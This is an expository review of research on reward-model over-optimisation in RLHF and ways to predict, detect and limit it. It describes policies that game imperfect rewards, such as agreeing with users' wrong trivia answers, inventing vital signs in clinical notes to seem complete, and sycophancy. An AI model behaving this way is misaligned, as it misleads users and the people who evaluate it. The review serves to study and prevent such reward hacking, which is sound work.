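Evidence from larger reward models is scarce. Coste et al., Eisenstein et al. and Ahmed et al. used reward models of at most 3 billion parameters in their experiments, and Zhang et al. left tests at around 70 billion to future work. Larger models may make fewer errors, but the gap between reward models with different pretraining did not close as model size increased from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

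## Can new labels or a corrected reward prevent over-optimisation?

New labels can correct errors shared by every reward model in an ensemble if the labels cover the answers the policy uses to exploit those errors. In one experiment, four rounds of labelling the latest policy's answers and refitting the reward model greatly reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Developers can also keep their existing labels and optimise against a set of plausible rewards. This raised peak quality in one test, but the result depends heavily on how the set is chosen.

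### Repeated rounds of labelling

In iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, refit the reward model, optimise a policy against it and repeat the process. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in 2022 because their reward model had been trained on too few high-quality answers to score them reliably.

Gao and colleagues used their RL law to predict the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. A round of length d/k adds

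(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

to the gold reward. Adding up all k rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd log k more than a single round over the same distance.

The derivation assumes that distances add up across rounds and that α and β stay the same. The first assumption fits the observation that, without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The second is more demanding, since each new reward model must be as reliable on the current policy's answers as the first was on the reference policy's, and the policy must still have as much room to improve.

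New rounds of labelling leave the α term unchanged. Gao and colleagues associate this term with the regressional effect, so under their interpretation, new rounds do not recover the gains lost to noise in the reward model's scores.

The formula also implies that k rounds put the peak k times as far from the initial policy and make it k times as high. With the invented coefficients from the earlier example (α = 0.6 and β = 0.2), four rounds would raise the peak gold reward from 1.48 to 5.9 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to hold only up to some number of rounds, because the RL law breaks down over very short distances.

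### What four rounds achieved

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. They varied the comparisons used to train each reward model, how they combined successive reward models, and the policy's starting point in each round.

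In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances, whether the reward model was trained on the newest comparisons, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all the comparisons so far. Training on all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, probably partly because there was four times as much data. But a reward model trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than the first one, with the same amount of data, so it matters which policy generated the answers.

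Averaging the scores or weights of successive 70-million-parameter reward models worked no better than using the latest model. With 160-million-parameter models, taking the mean or minimum of their scores worked nearly as well by the fourth round as pooling the data.

Restarting from the reference policy in every round was the most robust choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long optimisation had reduced the variety of its answers, so later rounds had few different answers to learn from. Blending the weights from the start and end of the previous round led to steady improvement on average, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

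For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds. This is consistent with the log k formula, in which the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. But the experiment does not test the formula directly, because the formula describes a policy that continues from where it stopped, which was the least successful option here. When the policy restarts each round, its distance from the reference policy does not accumulate, so any improvement has to come from a better reward model.

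Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every combination of choices. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, because averages can hide errors among the highest scores. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence.

More rounds of retraining might not remove the remaining over-optimisation. A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining settles on a stable reward model if, among other conditions, small changes to the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates this condition.

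### Which answers are worth labelling

The reference policy rarely produces the answers that optimisation will favour. In the earlier three-answer example, it gives the overrated answer C only 2% of the time, so a sample of ten answers has an 18% chance of including C. The policy optimised at λ = 0.1 gives C 66% of the time, so a sample of ten would almost certainly include it. But that policy gives answer B only 4% of the time, so the sample would probably not include B and could not then reveal an error in B's score.

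Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, worked out which sampling distribution gives the best worst-case guarantee. In their setting, developers label a sample of answers, use the labels to correct the proxy, and then optimise the policy against the corrected reward. Compared with the ideal policy, the result falls short in KL-penalised true reward by at most

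(coverage factor) · (variance of the remaining reward error) / (2λ),

where the variance is over the distribution that developers sample from. The coverage factor is large if training could produce a policy that gives some answer far more often than developers sample it.

The true reward is unknown, so the method uses a set of possible rewards around the proxy. Each of these rewards has its own optimal policy, and e(y) is the highest probability that any of these policies gives to answer y. The worst-case coverage factor is the largest ratio, across all answers, of e(y) to the probability of sampling y. The sampling probabilities add up to 1 and the values of e(y) add up to a total Z, so the largest ratio is at least Z. It equals Z when developers sample each answer with probability e(y)/Z, which is called envelope sampling.

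For a simple set of rewards, e(y) has an explicit formula. Let q be the answer's probability under the policy optimised for the uncorrected proxy, and suppose some reward in the set scores that answer higher by s and leaves the others unchanged. This multiplies the answer's odds by exp(s/λ), so

e(y) = q / (q + (1 − q) · exp(−s/λ)).

Dandapanthula and colleagues determine s by limiting the range and variance of the difference between the proxy and the other rewards in the set. In the three-answer example, the proxy's errors span 0.9 points. If the set allows errors that large, envelope sampling at λ = 0.1 picks each answer about a third of the time, and a sample of ten includes any given answer 98% of the time.

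The rule makes less difference for long texts. If every possible text has a probability far below exp(−s/λ), the formula multiplies all the probabilities by nearly the same factor, so envelope sampling is almost the same as sampling from the optimised policy.

They also studied a case in which the proxy overrates K bad answers that are equally likely under the reference policy and have a total probability of ε. Finding all of them takes on the order of K log K envelope samples, and no other sampling distribution needs substantially fewer. Sampling from the reference policy takes about 1/ε times as many. The proof assumes that a label corrects only the answer it describes, whereas training a real reward model on that label also changes its scores for similar answers.

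#### Tests on trivia and clinical notes

In one experiment, a 27-billion-parameter model answered 58 trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. It could give only the correct answer or the user's. The judge, another language model, rewarded agreement with the user. The model's error rate rose from 3.1% to 37.7% after optimisation against the uncorrected judge.

In a second experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments. The judge scored notes for completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra provided the true reward in place of physicians, and a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the judge's scoring instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. The table compares three sources of answers to label.

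| Result after training | Reference policy | Optimised policy | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: wrong answers, with 256 labels | 33.5% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Trivia: samples needed to label every answer | over 14,000 | 1,055 | 450 |
| Notes: three or more invented vital signs | 29 of 192 | 1 of 192 | 4 of 192 |
| Notes: unsupported claims per note | 6.7 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Notes: quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.589 | 0.680 | 0.666 |

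Labelling the reference policy's answers clearly worked worst. The other two sources did about equally well on the clinical notes, except that labelling the optimised policy's answers led to fewer unsupported claims. Their similar results are unsurprising because 17 of the 24 notes selected for labelling were the same.

Labelling answers from envelope sampling worked much better than labelling the optimised policy's answers only in a simulation where the proxy overrated four bad answers by very different amounts. The optimised policy mostly gave the most overrated answer, so labelling its answers corrected only that error. Iterated RLHF might find the other three errors in later rounds, as each correction pushes the policy towards the next one, whereas envelope sampling is meant to find all four at once.

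In the clinical results, envelope labels did more to prevent a decline in note quality than to improve it. After longer training with these labels, quality was 0.658, compared with 0.651 before any training. With labels from the reference policy's notes, it fell to 0.563.

### Optimising against a set of plausible rewards

A robust objective prepares the policy for errors that developers have not located. Wang and colleagues consider every reward function whose scores for a prompt differ from the proxy's by a total of at most δ, adding up the absolute differences over all answers. (Formally, the set contains probability distributions over reward functions within a Wasserstein distance of δ, but only their average rewards affect the result.)

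The standard robust approach maximises the lowest average reward in the set. In the worst case, the score of the policy's most common answer is δ too high, so the objective is

average proxy reward − δ · (probability of the most common answer).

Wang and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret, which is the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same reward function. Suppose the true score of answer y is δ higher than the proxy's. The best policy for that reward might always give y and gain the full δ, while the trained policy gains only δπ(y). The largest regret is therefore the maximum, over all answers y, of

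(proxy reward of y) + δ(1 − π(y)) − (average proxy reward).

Regret is a less conservative standard because an error that lowers every policy's reward equally cancels out. Suppose a policy always gives an answer that scores 1.0, the next best answer scores 0.6, and δ is 0.5. In the worst case, the policy's reward falls by 0.5, but the best alternative would beat it by only 0.1.

The table applies both objectives to the three-answer example, where the proxy scores C at 1.0, A at 0.6 and B at 0.4.

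| δ | Objective | P(C) | P(A) | P(B) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Worst-case reward | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | Worst-case regret | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| 1.1 | Worst-case reward | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 1.1 | Worst-case regret | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks the answers correctly, the regret objective yields at least as much true reward as the worst-case-reward objective. Here the proxy ranks the worst answer first, so the more cautious worst-case-reward objective does better. All four policies do worse than the reference policy, whose true reward is 0.743. Neither objective depends on how often the reference policy gives an answer, so both treat the rare answer C like any other.

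#### The regret objective in training

Solving this problem exactly is infeasible because a language model has far too many possible answers. The practical algorithm modifies GRPO by dividing a bonus among the sampled answers, giving larger shares to answers with a high proxy reward but a low probability. In the best version, δ also grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

With a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, this version reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Maximising worst-case reward gave only 0.79, and an ensemble with a penalty for disagreement reached 1.00. A version that gave the whole bonus to one answer reached 1.17, less than GRPO, so the details of the algorithm mattered. Gold reward could still fall after its peak with every method, so the regret objective raised the peak but did not eliminate over-optimisation.

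#### Rewards with a known correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define the set by correlation. It contains every reward that has a correlation of ρ with the proxy under the reference policy, the condition introduced in *Correlated Proxies*. With each reward measured in its own standard deviations, let P be the policy's gain in proxy reward. The lowest possible gain in true reward is

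ρP − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − P²),

and the method chooses the policy that maximises it.

The derivation follows that of the bound in *Correlated Proxies*, but splits the true reward, instead of the proxy, into two parts. The part proportional to the proxy contributes ρP, and the remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). The policy's total change from the reference policy has size √χ², and its component in the direction of the proxy is P. By Pythagoras's theorem, the rest of the change has size √(χ² − P²), so the remainder can lower the true reward by at most √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − P²).

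The older bound, (P − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²) / ρ, is looser. In the three-answer example at λ = 0.1, it allows true reward to fall by 0.22, while the new bound allows 0.186, which is the actual fall. The new bound is exact here because, with only three answers, the true reward happens to be the worst reward in the set.

In this example, maximising the new bound produces a policy that gives A 89% of the time and C 11% of the time. Its true reward is 0.85, compared with at most about 0.76 under the KL penalty. But this depends on knowing that the correlation ρ is 0.59. If developers assumed it was 0.9, the policy would always give C, the worst answer.

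Liu and colleagues tested their method in RLHF with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They report that it achieved better worst-case reward than the chi-squared penalty from *Correlated Proxies* or a five-member ensemble, and they describe its true reward as competitive with that of the other two methods. The better worst-case reward is weak evidence of better answers, because the method optimises for it.

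Liu and colleagues also worry that such a broad set makes the policy too cautious. Where possible, they narrow it to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration in a traffic simulation. Narrowing the set improved results when the features were right, but it helped less when the true reward depended on features missing from the list.

### Labels, computation and caution

Iterated RLHF needs new labels in every round, and Wolf and colleagues used about 4,000 comparisons over four rounds. The clinical-note experiment needed only eight labelled notes per run, because a language model could turn them into general scoring rules. Fitting a conventional reward model would take many more labelled notes.

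Robust objectives use no new labels during training, but developers need some to choose the set. Wang and colleagues estimated δ by comparing proxy and gold scores on a small set of prompts, and used gold scores to tune other settings. In practice, human labels would have to replace those gold scores. Liu and colleagues found no principled way to choose ρ. They did a full training run for each of several values and kept the policy with the best worst-case reward.

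The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Four rounds of iterated RLHF took about 35 hours on one A100 processor, even with the small models that Wolf and colleagues used, and pooling the data makes each reward model slower to train than the last. Envelope sampling requires training an extra policy against the uncorrected proxy before the final training run. The regret bonus adds almost no computation to GRPO. The correlation method needs no more computation than a chi-squared penalty for single answers, but in an insulin-dosing simulation with many steps, estimating the policy's drift more carefully increased training time from 7 to 37 hours.

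Caution also reduces the gains from a useful proxy. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, maximising worst-case reward achieved about two-thirds of PPO's peak gain. Restarting from the reference policy in each round is safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, but Wolf and colleagues note that it limits how far the policy can build on earlier improvements.

### When the labels are wrong

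New labels can correct a reward model only where the labellers are right. If evaluators approve polished wrong answers more often than correct ones, as in the earlier example, envelope sampling would just reproduce that preference in the reward model with fewer labels. Labels on an optimised policy's answers may even be less reliable than earlier ones, since Wen and colleagues found that evaluators made more mistakes when judging a model's answers after RLHF.

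A robust objective could in principle protect against labellers' mistakes, because its set of rewards can include some that disagree with the labellers. But it is hard to choose a large enough set. If developers estimate the proxy's accuracy from the same labellers' judgements, a reward model that has learned their mistakes will appear accurate. The estimate of δ will then be too small, or the estimate of ρ too high, and the objective will rely on the proxy for the answers that mislead the labellers.

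## Can over-optimisation be predicted or detected?

Developers can partly predict and detect over-optimisation. The usual test of a reward model, its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, predicts the quality of the trained policy only loosely. Tests on the policy's own answers give better warning, but they require knowing which of those answers are good. During training, developers can check the policy with a second reward model, but this misses any error that both reward models make.

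### What benchmark accuracy predicts

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy on RewardBench predicts the results of optimisation. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, and compared the gain in gold reward from optimising each proxy with the gain from optimising the gold model directly.

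The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Wen, Lou and colleagues call the relationship weak, although both correlations are moderate. The larger problem is that proxies with similar accuracy led to very different gains.

They also worked out what accuracy would imply if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Let s be the share of each extra point of proxy reward that reflects higher gold reward. Their formula simplifies to

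accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π.

An accuracy of 75% would mean that half of any extra proxy reward is real, and 90% would mean that about nine-tenths is. Not all the reward models followed this curve. With one gold model, gold reward hardly fell under best-of-n, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including some of similar accuracy. Independent normal noise can't make gold reward fall, so these proxies must have had other errors that did not show up in their accuracy.

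### Measuring the degree of over-optimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a benchmark that would reveal such errors. They tested 14 publicly available reward models on maths problems, where a correct solution is clearly better than an incorrect one.

For each problem, a policy wrote 1,024 answers. The researchers fitted the best-of-n law of Gao and colleagues, d(α − βd), to the proxy reward of the selected answers and again to their gold reward, for which they used either a strong reward model's score or simply whether the answer was correct. They define the degree of over-optimisation as

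γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the gold curve).

If the curves coincide, γ is zero. Suppose the proxy reward is d and the gold reward is d(1 − 0.3d), up to the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,024 sampling. The gold reward peaks at 2.8 nats and is a fifth below its peak at 5.9 nats, and γ is 0.95. If the gold reward is instead d(1 − 0.2d), it is still rising at 5.9 nats, but γ is 0.48. γ therefore measures how much the proxy overstates quality, and this overstatement can be large even before quality falls.

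Differences in γ explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results (r² above 0.7). They also predicted accuracy under best-of-64 sampling, which is less surprising because γ is calculated from best-of-n results. Measuring γ for one reward model required scoring over 500,000 answers, so Kim and colleagues tested how well 16 benchmark designs that need less scoring could predict γ. The table shows some of the results for one policy, with correctness as the gold reward.

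| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF (RewardBench's design) | 0.03 |
| One, written by a person | One from a random model | 0.25 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.82 |
| One from GPT-4o, in three styles | One from GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.41 |
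| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | 0.94 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.94 |

They draw three lessons for benchmark design:

- **Correct and incorrect answers should look alike.** The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and GPT-4o's rewritten versions 407, so a reward model could often separate human from machine-written answers by length alone.
- **Each prompt should have several answers.** In the last two rows, a reward model passes only if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one.
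- **The answers should come from many different models.** Restyling a single answer adds little variety.

Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark purely to predict γ. One design predicted γ with an r² close to 0.9 but PPO results with an r² of 0.74, while another design reached 0.83 for PPO. With so few reward models, this difference could easily be due to chance. Their stronger argument is that γ depends on how the policy is optimised, so a benchmark tuned to γ under best-of-n may suit only best-of-n.

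### What newer benchmarks measure

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced PPE, a benchmark that its developers checked against human opinion of policies trained using different reward models. According to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, they used Llama 3.1 8B to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each picked the answers they scored highest, and the researchers used DPO to train a separate policy on each model's picks. People then cast 12,190 votes on the policies' answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* compares 12 metrics across 12 domains to find which best predict such results. The reward models scored only the original model's answers, so the experiment did not test how well they would track human preferences if a policy kept adapting to their scores.

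*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents MRMBench, which tests whether a simple classifier can read six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity, from the reward model's internal representation of an answer, instead of having the model rank pairs of answers. This could reveal a weakness that doesn't show in a single accuracy figure, but only if the benchmark covers the quality concerned. Similarly, OpenAI's offline tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy because none of them measured it.

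For each quality, MRMBench scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the win rates of policies trained with PPO. However, the ten reward models tested differed only in their base model and amount of preference data, which ranged from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons. More data probably improved both the benchmark scores and the policies, so the test doesn't show that MRMBench can distinguish between reward models trained in different ways.

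*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the answers that a reward model scores highest. Best-of-64 sampling returns an answer from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time, so errors there matter far more than they do in an average over all answers. Using PPE's data, the researchers checked whether the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct more often than the average answer. This check failed in only six of 65 combinations of reward model and task, all of them programming tasks. In one of these, accuracy peaked with best-of-2 sampling and was 5.9 points lower with best-of-32.

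They then used half the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. In the six failing cases, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using n = 32. The check predicted where a limit would help with an AUROC of 98%, but ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 97%. Ranking accuracy can therefore be a useful warning when developers measure it on the same task and on answers from the policy they will use. The spread of the top scores, which requires no labels, had an AUROC of 36%, worse than guessing.

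### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores the policy's own answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with reward variance, the variance of the scores for one prompt over answers drawn from the policy.

For example, suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C a third of the time each, and almost never gives D.

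| | A | B | C | D | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | – | 0.17 |
| Accurate reward model | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −1.00 | 6 of 6 | 0.0003 |
| Less accurate reward model | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 5 of 6 | 0.20 |

Nearly all of the accurate model's score range separates D from the other answers, so the policy learns almost nothing from it. If training can adjust each answer's logit separately, one small step changes the logit in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. True reward then initially rises 22.5 times as fast with the less accurate model. At λ = 0.1, the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem has a true reward of 0.57 with the accurate model and almost 1 with the less accurate one. With a much smaller λ and longer training, the accurate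 model would lead to an equally high true reward.

Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to gradual training but not to best-of-n, which uses only the reward model's ranking of responses. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal for best-of-n.

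The researchers tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with a gold reward model. They trained five proxy reward models, varying the share of prompts whose comparisons used the policy's own answers. A sixth proxy ranked answers exactly as the gold model did but gave them more similar scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
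|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half and half | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold ranking with similar scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six proxies, and the artificial one contributes to the negative correlation. In the first few passes, a proxy raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, but with longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

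High variance therefore predicts fast learning, even when the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised proxy reward the most for every policy, but it did not produce the best gold reward because it was inaccurate. The best of the four also depended on the policy, so no single leaderboard can rank reward models correctly for every policy.

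The two studies differ on whether to test reward models on the policy's own answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low accuracy on those answers trained policies poorly, whereas Wen, Lou and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on them. This is probably because the reward models in Wen, Lou and colleagues' study differed only in how many labels were reversed at random, which should reduce accuracy on all kinds of answers.

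### Using a second reward model as a check

During training, developers can watch for over-optimisation by scoring the policy's answers with a second reward model that is not used to train it. Bai and colleagues did this in their split-data experiment, using one reward model for training and the other for checking.

This check requires no new labels, and using half the data for it may reduce the achievable gain only slightly. Under the law that Aouad and colleagues derived, cutting a dataset from 300,000 to 150,000 comparisons lowers that gain by about 3%.

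Comparing the training reward model's scores with a second model's understates over-optimisation when the two models share errors. Suppose true rewards and errors are normally distributed, the errors are independent of the true rewards, and the two models' errors are equally large, with a correlation of ρ. If the training model overrates the selected answers by some amount on average, the average gap between the two models' scores is only 1 − ρ times that amount, or half of it when ρ = 0.5.

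A reward model and the model used to check it share more mistakes when they have the same pretraining. In the best-of-64 test by Eisenstein and colleagues, a checking model with the same pretraining revealed less than half as much overrating as one with different pretraining. To reveal mistakes that both models learned from the labels, the check needs labels from people who don't make those mistakes.

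Developers could also compare the two models' full score distributions during training, instead of only their average scores, as Wolf and colleagues did with proxy and gold rewards.

### A robot planner that decides how hard to search

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested a way to set the strength of optimisation from a small number of comparisons, using simulated robots that plan their movements by search. At each step, the planner takes the plan proposed by a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, makes 256 noisy variations of it, and scores them with a reward model trained on preferences. It weights each variation by exp(score/λ) and carries out the first action of the weighted average. These weights exactly solve the KL-penalised problem over the 256 plans, so a lower λ means stronger optimisation.

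In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer, which the copied policy did every time. One author labelled 300 pairs of video clips, and the resulting reward model was 97% accurate on held-out comparisons. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search but never with hard search.

Held-out accuracy did not predict over-optimisation because the planner has to choose between very similar plans. The author could not decide 55 of the 300 pairs. When the researchers ordered all 300 by true reward instead, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when they left out those 55 close pairs. Another reward model, trained on 500 synthetic labels, had 88% held-out accuracy, but its scores for the planner's own plans correlated at only 0.07 with their true rewards.

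Their rule for when to search less uses the chi-squared bound from earlier. If the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of σ over the proposed plans, the planner can guarantee a gain in true reward of at least

proxy gain − σ · √χ².

The best guarantee comes from a chi-squared penalty with λ chosen so that λ√χ² = σ. If σ is at least the standard deviation of the scores, the planner can't guarantee any gain and should not search.

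To estimate σ, someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own plans. If the reward model agrees on a share c of them, its estimated correlation with true reward is

ρ = sin(π(c − 1/2)),

and σ is √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores. Agreement on 75% of pairs gives a correlation of 0.71. Agreement on 50% or less means that the planner should not search.

With rankings based on true reward, the robot succeeded in all 50 runs of the drawer task and all 50 of a plate-sliding task, earning 94% and 86% of the copied policy's reward, respectively. Averaging the plans without search did slightly better on both, so the rule prevented failures on these tasks but did not make the search useful. The method did improve on the copied policy for a hopping robot.

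The rule worked less well when the person who had labelled the reward model's training data also ranked the 100 pairs. The robot opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 when the other author ranked them. Correcting for the many ties also raised the success rate to 10 of 10. Disagreement among five reward models was not a reliable substitute for ranked pairs, because it understated the spread of errors by up to a factor of 2.8.

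The test used simulated robots with small reward models, and nobody has shown that 100 comparisons would be enough for a language model. But developers could run the same kind of test by ranking pairs of the current policy's answers at intervals during training.

### Signals that need no new human judgements

Developers can stop training when accuracy starts to fall on tasks with checkable answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked the correlation between proxy reward and accuracy while training a legal reasoning model with GRPO, and found that it stayed near zero and was often negative. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 points. A policy could still get worse at tasks without checkable answers, which this method doesn't measure.

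A limit on KL divergence would probably not have stopped this run in time, because the logged divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. If that figure covered whole answers, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in accuracy between the two checkpoints to about 8 points. Accuracy fell by more than that, which suggests that the log shows an average per token, though chance may also have contributed with so few questions. Developers who borrow a KL limit from another experiment therefore need to check that both experiments measure divergence in the same way.

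Changes in style are also easy to track. In the same legal experiment, a score for how confident and lawyerly the answers sounded rose from 0.89 to 0.94 between those two checkpoints. Developers can use such a score to detect a habit they already suspect, but style can also change when answers improve, so a rise alone isn't a reason to stop training.

Developers may be able to detect less familiar exploits from the networks' internal representations. Wang, Huo and colleagues grouped a reward model's representations of labelled answers into clusters for each quality in MRMBench. During PPO, they discarded any new answer that was too far from every cluster. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons, compared with about 57% for ordinary PPO and 54% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. Developers could treat a rising share of discarded answers as a signal to stop training,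 but the researchers used the distances only to filter training data.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared the policy's internal representations of eight over-optimised answers and eight normal ones, and found clear differences between the two groups. In one case, the reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies. Sixteen answers are too few to set a detection threshold, and the researchers already knew which ones were over-optimised.
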